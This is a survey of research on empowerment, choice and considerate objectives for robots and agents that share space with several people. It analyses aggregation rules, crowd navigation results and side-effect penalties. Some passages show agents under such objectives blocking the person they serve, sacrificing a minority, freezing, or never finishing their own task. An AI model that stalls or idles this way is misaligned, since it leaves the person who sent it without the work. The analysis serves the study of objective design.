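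Salge and Polani offer no rule for several humans. All their examples have one person and one robot, and they explicitly leave multi-agent empowerment aside for a technical reason. The standard calculation fixes a whole sequence of actions at the start and then checks where it leads, so nobody can respond to anyone else along the way. For example, two people who meet in a doorway usually get through because each reacts to the other. The calculation leaves out these reactions, so it can underestimate what both people are able to do.

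### A robot that lets pedestrians pass

Crowds were the first setting in this line of work where one robot affected the empowerment of several people at once. Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot to reach a goal on the far side of a group of pedestrians. Its reward at each step was

R = (1 − β) · I + β · R_task

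R_task is 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and a smaller penalty for coming uncomfortably close to someone. I is the estimated empowerment of the pedestrians, and β was 0.25, so empowerment had three times the weight of the task. (The update rule they give for training adds the two without weights.)

To estimate I, they used a grid around each pedestrian to record who was nearby and how fast each neighbor was moving. One neural network proposed an action for the pedestrian, a second predicted the resulting grids, and a third estimated the action from those grids. Empowerment is higher when varied actions are easier to recover from their results. If the robot is in the way, different actions lead to similar results, so the estimate falls.

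Van der Heiden and colleagues join every pedestrian's grid into one long list and compute a single information value for it. They do not state a sum, an average or a minimum over pedestrians. The action in the formula is one two-dimensional velocity, but it is unclear whose. Taken literally, the formula treats the crowd as one large person, although the paper also describes the robot as using an empowerment map for each human.

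The empowerment robot navigated among five simulated pedestrians in 500 test scenarios. The pedestrians followed ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance rule in which everyone does part of the dodging. The baselines were ORCA itself and three learned controllers, CADRL, LSTM-RL and SARL. The empowerment robot and SARL both reached their goal in 99% of the scenarios, with collision rates of 0.1% and 0.2% respectively. ORCA also reached 99% and never collided, but it took 12.3 seconds, compared with 10.9 for the empowerment robot.

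Van der Heiden and colleagues compared SARL and their own robot with a robot that the pedestrians could not see, so it had to do all the dodging itself. The main difference was how long the pedestrians took.

| Robot | Robot's travel time (s) | Pedestrians' travel time (s) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible to pedestrians | 11.5 | 9.1 | 0.73 |
| SARL | 10.6 | 10.7 | 0.77 |
| Trained with empowerment | 10.9 | 9.1 | 0.51 |

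Pedestrians were on average as fast with the empowerment robot as when they could not see a robot. SARL, which had learned that people would get out of its way, saved 0.3 seconds but delayed each pedestrian by 1.6 seconds on average. The empowerment robot also moved more smoothly, with lower jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

In one scene with five people, SARL overtook two pedestrians and forced a third to change course. The empowerment robot waited and let all three pass. All five people had reached their goals by the time the empowerment robot reached its own, compared with two when SARL did. However, the empowerment robot arrived at 10.5 seconds and SARL at 9.2, so the pedestrians had 1.3 seconds longer with the empowerment robot.

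In an interactive test, thirty people also each steered one pedestrian across the robot's path and then rated the robot's social behavior from 1 to 10. The empowerment robot received the highest scores, and the differences among the three robots were statistically significant. This is some evidence that people notice the effect, although they interacted with the robot only on a screen.

None of these results shows how the robot treats the worst-off pedestrian. An average travel time of 9.1 seconds could mean that everyone took 9.1 seconds, or that four people took 8 and one took 13.5.

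Later work has mostly treated the method as one option among many. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) cites it along with a successor that maximizes the entropy (variety) of pedestrians' actions. Empowerment is this variety minus the part that has no recognizable effect, so entropy alone can be high for someone whose varied movements get them nowhere.

### Judging robots by the crowd's average

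Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of a Lost Metric*, used human empowerment to evaluate robots instead of training them. The usual measures record whether a robot came too close to somebody, which misses the gradual loss of freedom before that point. Their measure has an explicit aggregation rule:

M = (1/N) · Σ_h (1/T_h) · Σ_t E_h(s_t)

They average each person's empowerment over the T_h steps until that person arrives, and then average over all N people. Their formula for E_h contains the maximum that defines empowerment, but they trained the network that represents the person's behavior to reproduce observed actions, so the result is closer to effective empowerment.

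The pedestrians again followed ORCA. They and the robot started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side, which crowded them together in the middle. Baddam and colleagues ran 500 trials with each of four robot controllers. Two used fixed rules (ORCA without a safety margin, and driving straight ahead at constant speed), and two were learned (SARL and a general-purpose algorithm called SAC). Under ORCA, SARL and SAC, empowerment started high, dropped as people met near the center and recovered afterwards. Empowerment also declined as the number of people increased, with only minor differences between controllers.

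The average differed significantly among the four controllers (p = 8.9 × 10⁻²⁶⁶). In pairwise comparisons, SAC and the straight-line robot each differed from the other three. The measure can therefore distinguish some controllers, but these results do not show whether people would prefer the one with the higher score, and Baddam and colleagues call for user studies to find out. A 2026 survey, *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, already lists their evaluation among its benchmarks for social compliance.

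Average empowerment can stay high even when the robot blocks one pedestrian. Suppose ten people are crossing. Under one controller, nine have 3 bits of empowerment and the tenth, pinned against a wall by the robot, has none, so the average is 2.7. That is higher than under another controller that leaves all ten with 2.6 bits. In a crowd of 50, one person with no empowerment lowers the average from 3 bits to 2.94, a drop that could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation between trials. Reporting the lowest individual value next to the average would reveal the problem without new data, since Baddam and colleagues already compute a value for each person.

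Averaging over time can also give a failed trial a higher score than a successful one. A trial ends as soon as there is a collision, and Baddam and colleagues include failed trials in their analysis. They acknowledge that controllers with low success rates can therefore have high empowerment. For example, suppose that everyone has 3 bits of empowerment for six seconds, 1 bit for six seconds in the crush, and 3 bits for another six. A completed crossing averages 2.33 bits, but a trial that ends in a collision after eight seconds averages 2.5 because it leaves out most of the crush.

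These flaws are tolerable in a measure that people read alongside success rates, but they would be more serious in an objective. Baddam and colleagues suggest that designers could use such measures to shape a robot's behavior. For a fixed number of people, maximizing the average is the same as maximizing the sum, so it also allows minority sacrifice.

### Do these robots freeze in dense crowds?

Cautious robots can come to a halt among people, a long-known difficulty called the "freezing robot problem". In the classic version, a robot first predicts where everybody might walk and then looks for a path that avoids all those places. In a dense crowd, the predictions cover all the available space, so the robot finds no path and stops. People would have made room for it, but its predictions don't account for that.

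Rewarding a robot for pedestrians' empowerment could give it a second reason to stop. The reward formula of van der Heiden and colleagues gives an idea of when. Suppose people stream past without end, and crossing takes five steps, each of which lowers the empowerment term by δ compared with waiting. With their discount factor of 0.9, crossing lowers the total discounted reward by about 3.1δ, while reaching the goal raises it by about 0.16. A loss of a tenth of a bit per step would then make waiting forever the better choice. With the unweighted version in their update rule, the loss would have to be about a quarter of a bit per step.

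This differs from the gridlock in the one-lane corridor, where everybody would have had more options if the assistant had acted. Here the pedestrians lose nothing while the robot waits, unless it is standing in someone's way. Waiting hurts whoever sent the robot, and I includes that person only if they are in the crowd.

Neither study tested for freezing. With five pedestrians, the robot of van der Heiden and colleagues reached its goal within the 20-second limit in 99% of the scenarios, so it was not freezing there. But the pedestrians had their own destinations, so the crowd thinned out and the robot only had to wait briefly. Van der Heiden and colleagues kept the number of people fixed and left varying it to future work.

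Baddam and colleagues varied the size of the crowd, but their success rates don't separate collisions from timeouts, so a robot that stood still until time ran out would count the same as one that drove into somebody. SAC succeeded in 99% of trials, ORCA in 45.6%, SARL in 44% and the straight-line robot in 5%. None of these rates is for a robot they trained to maximize human empowerment. It is still unknown whether such a robot would freeze in a dense crowd. Finding out would take little more than adding pedestrians and recording timeouts separately.

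### What "social empowerment" adds to the reward

Later in 2020, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, applied empowerment to teams of artificial agents. Agents that train together often learn to expect particular behavior from their partners and stop reacting to what the partners actually do. To prevent this, they added a second term to the team's shared task reward r:

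R = r + E

E takes one of two forms. Neither is the sum of the agents' individual empowerment, although later authors have said that this paper uses that sum.

The first form is transfer empowerment, which here measures how much one agent's action could influence another agent's next action. For an agent j, E is the sum of the influence that all the other agents could have on j's next action. It therefore measures how responsive agent j is to its teammates, not how much any of them can do.

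The second form, joint empowerment, treats the team as a single agent and measures the most information that all the agents' actions together can carry about the next state. On the staircase with the shared lamp, joint empowerment is 1 bit, while Anna's and Ben's individual values can add up to 2 bits. Joint empowerment is never lower than any one agent's own empowerment. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues introduced it to save computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents.

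Neither form would ensure fair treatment if the other agents were people. Suppose a robot has four possible actions and serves Anna and Ben. If it obeys only Anna, her transfer empowerment is 2 bits and Ben's is zero. If Anna decides whether it moves left or right and Ben decides whether it moves fast or slowly, each has 1 bit. The sum and the joint figure are both 2 bits in either case, so the robot gets the same reward whether it obeys both people or only Anna.

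The extra term improved coordination in the experiments. In one task, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. MADDPG, a standard method for training teams, succeeded in 80.5% of episodes, compared with 89.9% with transfer empowerment and 95.9% with joint empowerment. Joint empowerment also reduced the collision figure from 53.3% to 13.3%. In another task, a speaker with only five symbols guided a listener to one of six landmarks, past obstacles the listener could not see. The listener reached the target in 61.1% of episodes with transfer empowerment, compared with 40.5% under MADDPG. Three simulated cars trained with joint empowerment also collided less than half as often at junctions, and one gave way to let the others merge. All of these agents shared the same task reward, so none could gain at another's expense.

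## Altruistic agents rewarded only for another agent's choices

In 2021, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, tried to train a helper without any task reward. Their altruistic agent learns from an estimate of how many states another agent, the leader, can reach. Nobody tells it what the leader wants. The paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022, uses choice where earlier work on assistance had used empowerment. The altruistic agent's policy π_A solves

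maximize over π_A the sum Σ_t γ^t · C_L(s_t)

C_L(s_t) is the leader's choice in state s_t, and γ is the discount factor. The altruistic agent's own choice does not appear in the formula, whereas the dungeon companion's objective included its own empowerment.

### Three ways to estimate choice

Franzmeyer and colleagues propose three versions of C_L. The state the leader will be in n steps from now, if it follows its policy π_L, is denoted S_{t+n}.

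- Discrete choice is the number of states that S_{t+n} can take with a probability above zero.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of S_{t+n}, −Σ p(s′) · log2 p(s′), where p(s′) is the probability that the leader ends up in state s′.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, −Σ π_L(a) · log2 π_L(a).

Discrete choice requires knowing which states the leader can reach, but not how likely each one is. A state the leader reaches once in a million attempts counts as much as one it reaches every time. Counting also becomes impractical when there are very many states. Entropic choice requires the probabilities, which a designer can estimate by sampling the leader's behavior. It never exceeds the logarithm of discrete choice, and the two are equal when all reachable states are equally likely. Immediate choice requires only the leader's current action probabilities. It equals entropic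 choice for one step ahead if different actions always lead to different states. None of the three requires the leader's reward function.

An invented example, a corridor of four cells with a door in the middle, shows how the estimates can differ. The leader starts in the second cell, just left of the door. At each step it can go left, go right or stay, and if a wall or a shut door blocks its move, it stays. Discrete and entropic choice use a two-step horizon. One version of the leader picks its actions at random. The other wants something at the far end. While the door is shut, it picks one of the two cells on its side at random at each step. Once the door is open, it goes right 90% of the time, and goes left or stays 5% of the time each.

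| Leader | Estimate | Door shut | Door open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | Discrete choice (states) | 2 | 4 |
| Acts at random | Entropic choice (bits) | 0.99 | 1.89 |
| Acts at random | Immediate choice (bits) | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Wants to reach the far end | Discrete choice (states) | 2 | 4 |
| Wants to reach the far end | Entropic choice (bits) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Wants to reach the far end | Immediate choice (bits) | 1.00 | 0.57 |

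With the random leader, immediate choice is the same whether the door is open or shut, because the leader pushes against the shut door as often as it walks through the open one. This breaks the assumption that different actions have different results. With the purposeful leader, opening the door lowers both entropy-based estimates, because a leader heading for a goal behaves more predictably. An altruistic agent that maximized either estimate over these few steps would keep the door shut. Discrete choice avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how often the leader uses an option.

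The two entropy-based estimates don't use the leader's goal directly, but they do use the leader's policy, which depends on that goal. They are therefore goal-agnostic only in a limited sense. Effective empowerment has the same weakness.

### Leaving out the altruistic agent's own movements

With two agents, the state of the world includes both of their positions. Suppose the door opens only while the altruistic agent stands on a switch. If it stays there, the leader can reach four cells, so there are 4 × 1 = 4 joint states. If it wanders among three cells instead, the door stays shut and the leader can reach only two cells, but there are 2 × 3 = 6 joint states, so an agent that maximized the number of reachable joint states would wander.

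Franzmeyer and colleagues solve this by conditioning on the altruistic agent's actions over the same n steps, A_A:

EC_n(s) = H(S_{t+n} | A_A, π_L, s)

H is entropy, and the bar means that the actions after it are treated as known. Once the altruistic agent's actions are known, its position adds no variety, at least if moves are deterministic. That leaves only the leader's variety, and in the example the altruistic agent then prefers the switch.

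### Doors and dead ends

The first experiments used small grids, where both agents could move in four directions or stay still. Franzmeyer and colleagues mapped the three estimates for a leader that moved at random. The maps looked similar, with high values in open areas and the lowest values in a dead end. They then trained a leader to fetch an apple, froze its policy and trained the altruistic agent beside it.

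In the door scenario, the apple was behind a door that stayed open only while the altruistic agent stood on a switch. The experiments used horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. With long horizons and the higher discount factor, the altruistic agent went to the switch and the leader got its apple. With short horizons and the lower discount factor, the altruistic agent did nothing useful, because opening the door doesn't change what a leader several cells away can do in the next step.

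The second scenario tested whether the altruistic agent would stay out of the leader's way. The apple lay in a dead end that the leader could enter without help. With the higher discount factor, the altruistic agent kept its distance when the horizon was long, but stood at the entrance and blocked the leader when it was short.

The measure itself causes this failure. In an open area, the leader has five possible next positions, or up to 2.32 bits of one-step choice. At a dead end it has two, or 1 bit. If the leader would otherwise walk into the dead end and stay, an altruistic agent that blocks the way raises the leader's choice by up to 1.32 bits at every step, even though the leader wants to be there. This incentive disappears when the horizon is long enough for the leader to reach every cell. The leader can then reach as many cells from the dead end as from anywhere else, and blocking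 the entrance cuts some of them off.

The remedy therefore works only if the leader can get out again. Landing a spacecraft and having a child, the two cases from research on a single user, would still count as a loss of choice over any horizon. Franzmeyer and colleagues compare picking the horizon and the discount factor to tuning other settings in reinforcement learning. But they could see which settings worked because they knew where the apple was, and a designer who doesn't know what people want can't check the settings that way.

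They also ran the method of Du and colleagues on both grids. With that method, the agent opened the door only with a horizon of 3 and kept the dead end clear only with a horizon of 1, so no single horizon worked for both grids, whereas their own method had settings that did. The comparison is useful for these two procedures and layouts, but it provides little evidence about choice and empowerment in general, since Du's method also relies on a rough proxy.

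### Foraging for apples and a game of tag

In the two larger environments, Franzmeyer and colleagues used only immediate choice, because predicting the leader's state many steps ahead took too much computation. They calculated it directly from the leader's policy. An appendix describes how to estimate choice from observed transitions instead. An assistant would have to do this with a person, because it can't look up a person's action probabilities.

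The second environment was a foraging game in which two agents must stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to collect it. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a pair of agents on a shared reward, then kept one as the leader and replaced the other with an untrained altruistic agent. The leader's immediate choice was higher on average with a cooperative partner than with one that acted at random, so it was a reasonable proxy for success in this game. The opposite happens in the four-cell corridor, and the relationship isn't guaranteed to hold in other environments.

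They compared the altruistic agent with three others: one that acted at random, one that explored as widely as possible, and one trained on the leader's true reward. On average over five training runs, the altruistic agent helped the leader collect about as much as the agent trained on the true reward did, and far more than the other two did.

The third environment was a game of tag in continuous space. Several chasers tried to catch the leader, while three altruistic agents were each rewarded for the leader's immediate choice. The altruistic agents also received a small penalty for leaving the playing area, so in this experiment their reward was not purely internal. To check how much the penalty contributed, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained other agents on the penalty alone. They also ran the game with random helpers, with no helpers, and with helpers trained on the leader's own reward.

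The chasers caught the leader least often when it had the altruistic agents, less often even than when it had helpers trained on its own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues argue that this is because the leader's reward changes only when something happens, such as a capture, whereas its immediate choice gives the helpers feedback at every step. The result is evidence that choice is a good training signal, but not that it is a better objective, since helpers that fully optimized the leader's reward would do at least as well on that reward.

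### Who was helped and who was an opponent

The leader was the only beneficiary in all three experiments. On the grids and in the foraging game, the only other agent was the altruistic one, which gave up its own freedom of movement to stand on the switch. Only the game of tag had other agents with something to lose, the chasers. The altruistic agents protected the leader by interfering with the chasers, whose choice did not count toward the altruistic agents' reward.

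That is unobjectionable in a game where the chasers are opponents by design, but the objective itself doesn't specify who is an opponent. If the designer named a chaser as the leader, the same formula would reward the altruistic agents for increasing that chaser's choice, whatever happened to the agent it was chasing. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that selfish and altruistic behavior in their framework differ only in whose empowerment an agent maximizes. They contrast this with an earlier reward by Jaques and colleagues (2019) for influencing what other agents do, which an agent can earn whether or not its influence benefits anyone.

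According to Yang and colleagues, earlier research on goal-agnostic assistance either involves one assistant and one simulated person or treats the user and bystanders as adversaries. The three experiments fit this description. None includes a person whom the assistant should neither help nor hinder.

### Serving two people with one switch

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested two beneficiaries once, in an appendix about sharing resources. The altruistic agent increased the variety of their joint state, a measure that does not reflect how choice is divided between them. Franzmeyer and colleagues also pooled the failure rates, so these don't show whether one beneficiary failed more often than the other.

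The obvious alternative is to estimate each person's choice separately and add up the estimates. Using discrete or entropic choice made no difference on the grids when the altruistic agent had a single leader, but with two people the choice of measure can determine who gets help.

Suppose an altruistic agent can hold open one of two doors. Anna is in a room of 20 cells, and her door leads to a hall with 30 more. Ben is in a room of two cells, and his door leads to a passage with 10 more. The horizon is long enough for each person to reach every cell accessible to them, and all of those cells are equally likely, so entropic choice is the logarithm of discrete choice.

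| Door held open | Anna's cells | Ben's cells | Sum of discrete choice | Sum of entropic choice (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | 50 | 2 | 52 | 6.6 |
| Ben's | 20 | 12 | 32 | 7.9 |

With discrete choice, the agent opens Anna's door because the hall is larger than the passage. With entropic choice, it opens Ben's door because going from 2 cells to 12 is a sixfold increase.

The two rules still differ after the first person has gone through. Under the sum of discrete choice, once Anna is in the hall, she would lose 20 cells if the agent let go of her door, while Ben would gain only 10 if it opened his. The agent therefore stays where it is, and Ben never gets out. Under the sum of entropic choice, once Ben is in the passage, he loses only two of his 12 cells, or about 0.3 bits, if the agent lets go of his door. Anna gains 1.3 bits if it opens hers, so the agent moves over and helps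 her too. Adding entropies is the better rule here, although it can still lead to minority sacrifice.

In the game of tag, adding the chasers' choice to the leader's with equal weight might also lead the altruistic agents to stop protecting the leader, because holding back several chasers to protect one leader could lower the total. To prevent this, the designer would have to give the chasers less weight, which requires judging what they are trying to do. A goal-agnostic objective is supposed to make such judgments unnecessary.

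The agent could instead serve one person at a time. If it always serves the person with the least choice, it will hold Ben's door open indefinitely, since Ben has at most 12 cells and Anna never has fewer than 20. If their rooms are identical, the rule can fail in another way. As soon as the agent opens Anna's door, Ben has less choice, so it leaves for his switch, and when it gets there, Anna has less. If each of them needs a few steps to reach their door, the door may shut before they arrive. The agent then keeps moving but neither person gets out, as in gridlock, although both could if it stayed at each switch a little longer.

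Another way to cover several people is to stop rewarding the AI for their choices. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024) discusses Franzmeyer and colleagues' definition of altruism and instead proposes a motivation for "kindness", in which the AI maximizes the discounted sum of the rewards of all the individuals it knows. This accounts for what people want, so the AI would not keep a leader away from an apple in a dead end. However, the AI has to estimate each individual's state, reward function and policy, which reintroduces the risk of inferring goals wrongly. It can also sacrifice a minority to increase the sum, and it ignores individuals it doesn't know about.

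### When other people affect where someone can go

Even with a good rule for combining people's choices, each individual estimate can be wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that the choice measure assumes that the states a person can reach depend only on that person's own actions. This assumption holds for someone alone on a grid but fails in several ways when a bystander is present.

If Ben is standing in a narrow hallway, Anna cannot reach the rooms behind him, although a count based on the floor plan includes them. Similarly, if there are six free seats, Anna and Ben can each reach any of them, but they cannot both take the same one. Multiplying their separate counts gives 6 × 6 = 36 ways for them to sit down, but there are only 6 × 5 = 30.

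Other people can also make someone's choice look greater than it is. The passenger whose driver picks one of four stations at random has 2 bits of entropic choice but no control. An assistant that maximized this passenger's entropic choice would score highest when the driver was as erratic as possible.

Franzmeyer and colleagues' conditioning removes this false variety when the altruistic agent causes it. A designer could extend the idea by conditioning on everyone else's actions. The passenger's destination is certain given the driver's decision, so the passenger's entropic choice correctly falls to zero. If actions have deterministic results, this version of entropic choice equals the person's effective empowerment when everyone else's actions are known.

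But other people's actions are usually not known in advance, which matters on the staircase with the shared lamp. If Anna flips her switch half the time, the conditioned measure gives her 1 bit, because the lamp's state still depends on her once we know what Ben did. It gives her 1 bit even if Ben flips his switch at random, although she then has no control over the lamp. An altruistic agent operating the second switch could likewise flip it at random, making Anna's switch useless, without reducing its own reward. Conditioning can therefore detect that an agent is blocking someone, but not that it is making the results of their actions unpredictable.

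Effective empowerment without the conditioning does detect this, and Yang and colleagues use it to measure effects on bystanders. They also trained assistants to maximize a user's discrete or entropic choice. In their example grids, these assistants disempowered the bystander, as did assistants trained on empowerment.

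## Agents with their own task that also protect what others may want to do later

The altruistic agents of Franzmeyer and colleagues only had to help others, but most robots have a job of their own to finish, often in a place that other people will use afterwards. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) therefore combines an agent's reward for its own task with a second reward for how well others can act once it has finished. In one example, students share a kitchen, and whoever cooks first affects what the next person can make.

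### A second reward at the end of the task

The agent acts alone until it reaches a terminal state, which ends its task. The others then act, each following a fixed policy that the agent cannot change. For an action a that leads from state s to state s′, the agent receives

α_1 · r_1(s, a, s′) if the task continues, and

α_1 · r_1(s, a, s′) + γ · α_2 · F(𝒱, P, s′) if s′ is terminal.

The reward for the agent's own task is r_1, and γ is the discount factor. 𝒱 is a list of value functions that the others might have. A value function V gives the total reward someone can expect from a state onward, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right one. F is the aggregation rule. Alamdari and colleagues call the weights α_1 and α_2 "caring coefficients". The agent ignores everyone else if α_2 is zero, and ignores its own task if α_1 is zero.

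They define three versions of F:

- The expected value is Σ P(V) · V(s′).
- The worst case is the lowest V(s′) among all value functions with a probability above zero.
- The negative-change rule is Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s_0)), where s_0 is the state in which the agent started. Losses lower the agent's reward, but gains above the starting level do not raise it.

An entry in 𝒱 can stand for one person, for one guess about what a person wants, or for a whole group. A probability of 10% can therefore mean one person in ten or a 10% doubt about a single person, and the formula treats the two alike. To distinguish people, Alamdari and colleagues give each person i a separate weight, which changes the second reward to

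γ · Σ_i α_i · Σ_j P(V_ij) · V_ij(s′)

where V_ij is the j-th guess about person i's value function. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in the preprint of *Be Considerate*, also replace the sum over people with a minimum, but do not test that version. Its weights can backfire. If two people have values of 4 and 5, doubling the first person's weight turns the 4 into an 8, and the minimum then protects the second person instead. With negative values, a larger weight does give a person more protection. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, suggest two further ways to combine people, the generalized Gini function and voting within subgroups.

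In another version, the agent protects skills instead of expected rewards. F is then the probability that the next person can start what they want to do from the state the agent leaves behind.

These objectives are only partly goal-agnostic, because the agent needs a list of what people might want and the probability of each item. An advantage over empowerment is that the designer can leave useless toggles off the list. However, Alamdari and colleagues do not explain how to obtain a realistic list, and they warn that an inaccurate one could make the agent harmful.

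### What the agent did for others, and what it cost

All the experiments used simulated agents in simple environments, and each step reduced an agent's reward by 1. In four kitchen scenarios, Alamdari and colleagues compared an agent using the expected-value rule, with both weights at 1, to one without the second reward and one that considered only what it might want to do later itself. The table lists the extra steps for the acting agent, then those for the next agent.

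| Scenario | No second reward | Considers its own future | Considers the next agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, cannot finish | 1, cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad scenario, an agent without the second reward leaves the fridge open, and the food spoils. In the peanut scenario, the next agent has an allergy. An agent that considers only its own future wipes the kitchen, which takes one step, but the next agent needs it disinfected, which takes two. In the salt scenario, the acting agent is tall and may put the salt on a shelf that the next agent can't easily reach. In the last scenario, the acting agent turns on the oven for someone who wants to bake.

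The weight α_2 determines how much of its own reward the agent gives up for the other agent. In a grid world where two agents each build a box and share a single key, an agent with α_2 = 0 took the key when it left, so the next agent could not build anything. With a small positive weight, it returned the key. At high weights, it also carried extra wood to the factory for the next agent, which reduced its own reward by 12, and the two agents' average reward fell. This follows from the formula, since at a weight of 5 the agent will give up almost 5 units of its own reward for the other agent to gain 1.

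The preprint includes a version in which both agents act at the same time and the first also receives the second's reward, multiplied by a weight, at every step. When the first agent kept the key, it scored −24 and the second scored −123. When it returned the key, they scored −25 and −33, so returning it was worthwhile for the first agent at any weight above 1/90. At weights above 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, and they scored −33 and −25.

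In another experiment, six agents with different entrances all wanted to play with a doll, and the first decided where to leave it. With a weight of 10, the first agent left the doll close to most of the agents under the expected-value rule, and where the farthest agent's walk was as short as possible under the worst-case rule. Under the negative-change rule, it left the doll in its original place, because moving it would have made things worse for one agent.

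In a garden scenario, the shortest path crosses Alice's flowers, and she loses 20 units whenever someone walks on them. When the agent gave Alice no weight, it took that path. With a weight of 1, it walked around the garden. With a weight of 10, it gave up 50 units to build a fence, which also forced Bob to take the longer path. Keeping Bob off the flowers saves Alice 20 units, so building the fence is worthwhile once her weight is somewhat above 2.5.

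The skills version can leave one person without any access. In one example, five people may later need a key to collect packages, and the agent can store it in one of three places. Two people can get into the nearest room, four into the next, and all five into a common area farther away. The agent chose the nearest room at a weight of 1, the second at 5 and the common area at 25. At a weight of 5, each person's access is worth only one step to the agent, so it shut out the fifth person to save at most five steps.

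Larger groups make this worse because the probabilities must add up to 1. Among 100 equally likely people, a weight of 25 makes each person's access worth a quarter of a step. Giving each person a separate weight avoids this dilution. Even a key in the common area helps only those who know where it is. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the approach to some effects on what others know and believe.

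### Earlier penalties protected the agent's own options

The agent that considered only its own future imitated earlier research on side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase that stands on its shortest path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward when states become harder to reach than they would be from a baseline state:

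(1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, and |S| is the number of states. The baseline can be the starting state or the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Attainable utility preservation, a method by Turner and colleagues, uses a set of reward functions instead of states and penalizes any increase or decrease in how much of each reward the agent could collect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes rewarding the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach a particular state.

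All three methods measure what the agent itself can still do. If it locks a storeroom and keeps the key, it can still get in, so it loses little or nothing by any of these measures, even though everyone else is locked out. Yang and colleagues add that a bystander can lose influence even when every state remains reachable. Penalizing a fall in empowerment would also miss some losses, because empowerment can stay the same when one reachable state replaces another, as Krakovna and colleagues note in their 2020 paper.

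Newer methods have not fully solved this problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's strength during operation to limit how often violations occur. In principle, a designer could score each person's prospects, but would still have to combine the scores. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), an agent estimates another agent's value by applying its own value function from the other's position. This requires both agents to have the same available actions, so it would not suit the tall cook.

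### Improving prospects or only avoiding losses

Under the expected-value rule, one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Suppose two equally likely people both have a value of 10, and an action would change their values to 16 and 6. The expected value rises from 10 to 11, so the agent has a reason to act. Under the negative-change rule, the 16 counts only as 10, and the result falls to 8. The agent would act only if the benefit to its own task outweighed this drop.

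The preprint warns that, despite this protection, the agent might still cause harm and then do just enough good to compensate. That can happen whenever a single value function covers both. If the function represents a group, one member's gain can offset another's loss.

The choice of baseline also affects whether the agent interferes with other people. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a customer is about to eat a dish of sushi from a conveyor belt. With the starting state as the baseline, some penalties led the agent to take the dish away, because eating it is irreversible. The future-task agent also took the dish in every episode when it had no baseline, but never took it when the baseline was what would happen if the agent did nothing. The negative-change rule uses the starting state, so it can also count losses that someone else causes against the agent.

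A baseline of doing nothing avoids this interference, but then the agent has no reason to help someone who is already in trouble. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, tested this case in a grid world based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a vat to save a child. Besides rewarding the agent for reaching a goal, they penalized it for losses in its own prospects compared with doing nothing and rewarded it for improvements in the trapped person's prospects.

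In the four layouts with a trapped person, the agent with only the penalty rescued the person in at most 0.3% of episodes, while the agent with both terms did so in at least 99.5%. The penalty was still useful when nobody was trapped. In the simplest such layout, 99% of the vats survived when the agent had both terms, but under 1% did when it had only the term for helping others.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of rewarding improvements, because the penalty was based on the agent's prospects and the other term on the person's. Tong and colleagues also estimate the person's prospects as if the agent were in the same position. None of the layouts includes people with conflicting interests.

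### How the agent can come to a standstill

The second reward arrives only when the agent finishes, which can give it a reason never to finish. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, γ is 0.9, α_2 is 2, and the next person needs 15 steps for their own task, a discounted value of about −7.9. If the agent finishes in one step, its total reward is −1 − 0.9 × 2 × 7.9, or about −15. If it never finishes, its total is only −10. The next person then never gets to start, because they have to wait for the agent to finish, and the formula doesn't count the waiting as a loss. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will finish if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and finishing is always possible. The skills version does not create this incentive, because its second reward is never negative.

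The worst-case rule can make a robot do nothing even without discounting. For example, suppose a robot can do one of 100 tidying jobs in a workshop overnight, each worth 2 units to it, or do nothing. One of 100 equally likely people will come in the next morning. Each person has a value of 10 unless the robot has done the one job that would leave them unable to work, in which case their value is 0. This job is different for each person. With both weights at 1, doing nothing scores 10. Under the worst-case rule, any job scores 2 + 0 = 2, so the robot does nothing, although each job has a 99% chance of harming nobody. The expected-value and negative-change rules both give any job a score of 2 + 9.9 = 11.9, so the robot does a job.

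If the list contained only ten possible people, 90 jobs would remain acceptable. A designer who tries to list everyone leaves the robot with fewer jobs, because each added person rules out another one. This happens however unlikely the person is to appear, since the worst-case rule applies equally to anyone whose probability is above zero.

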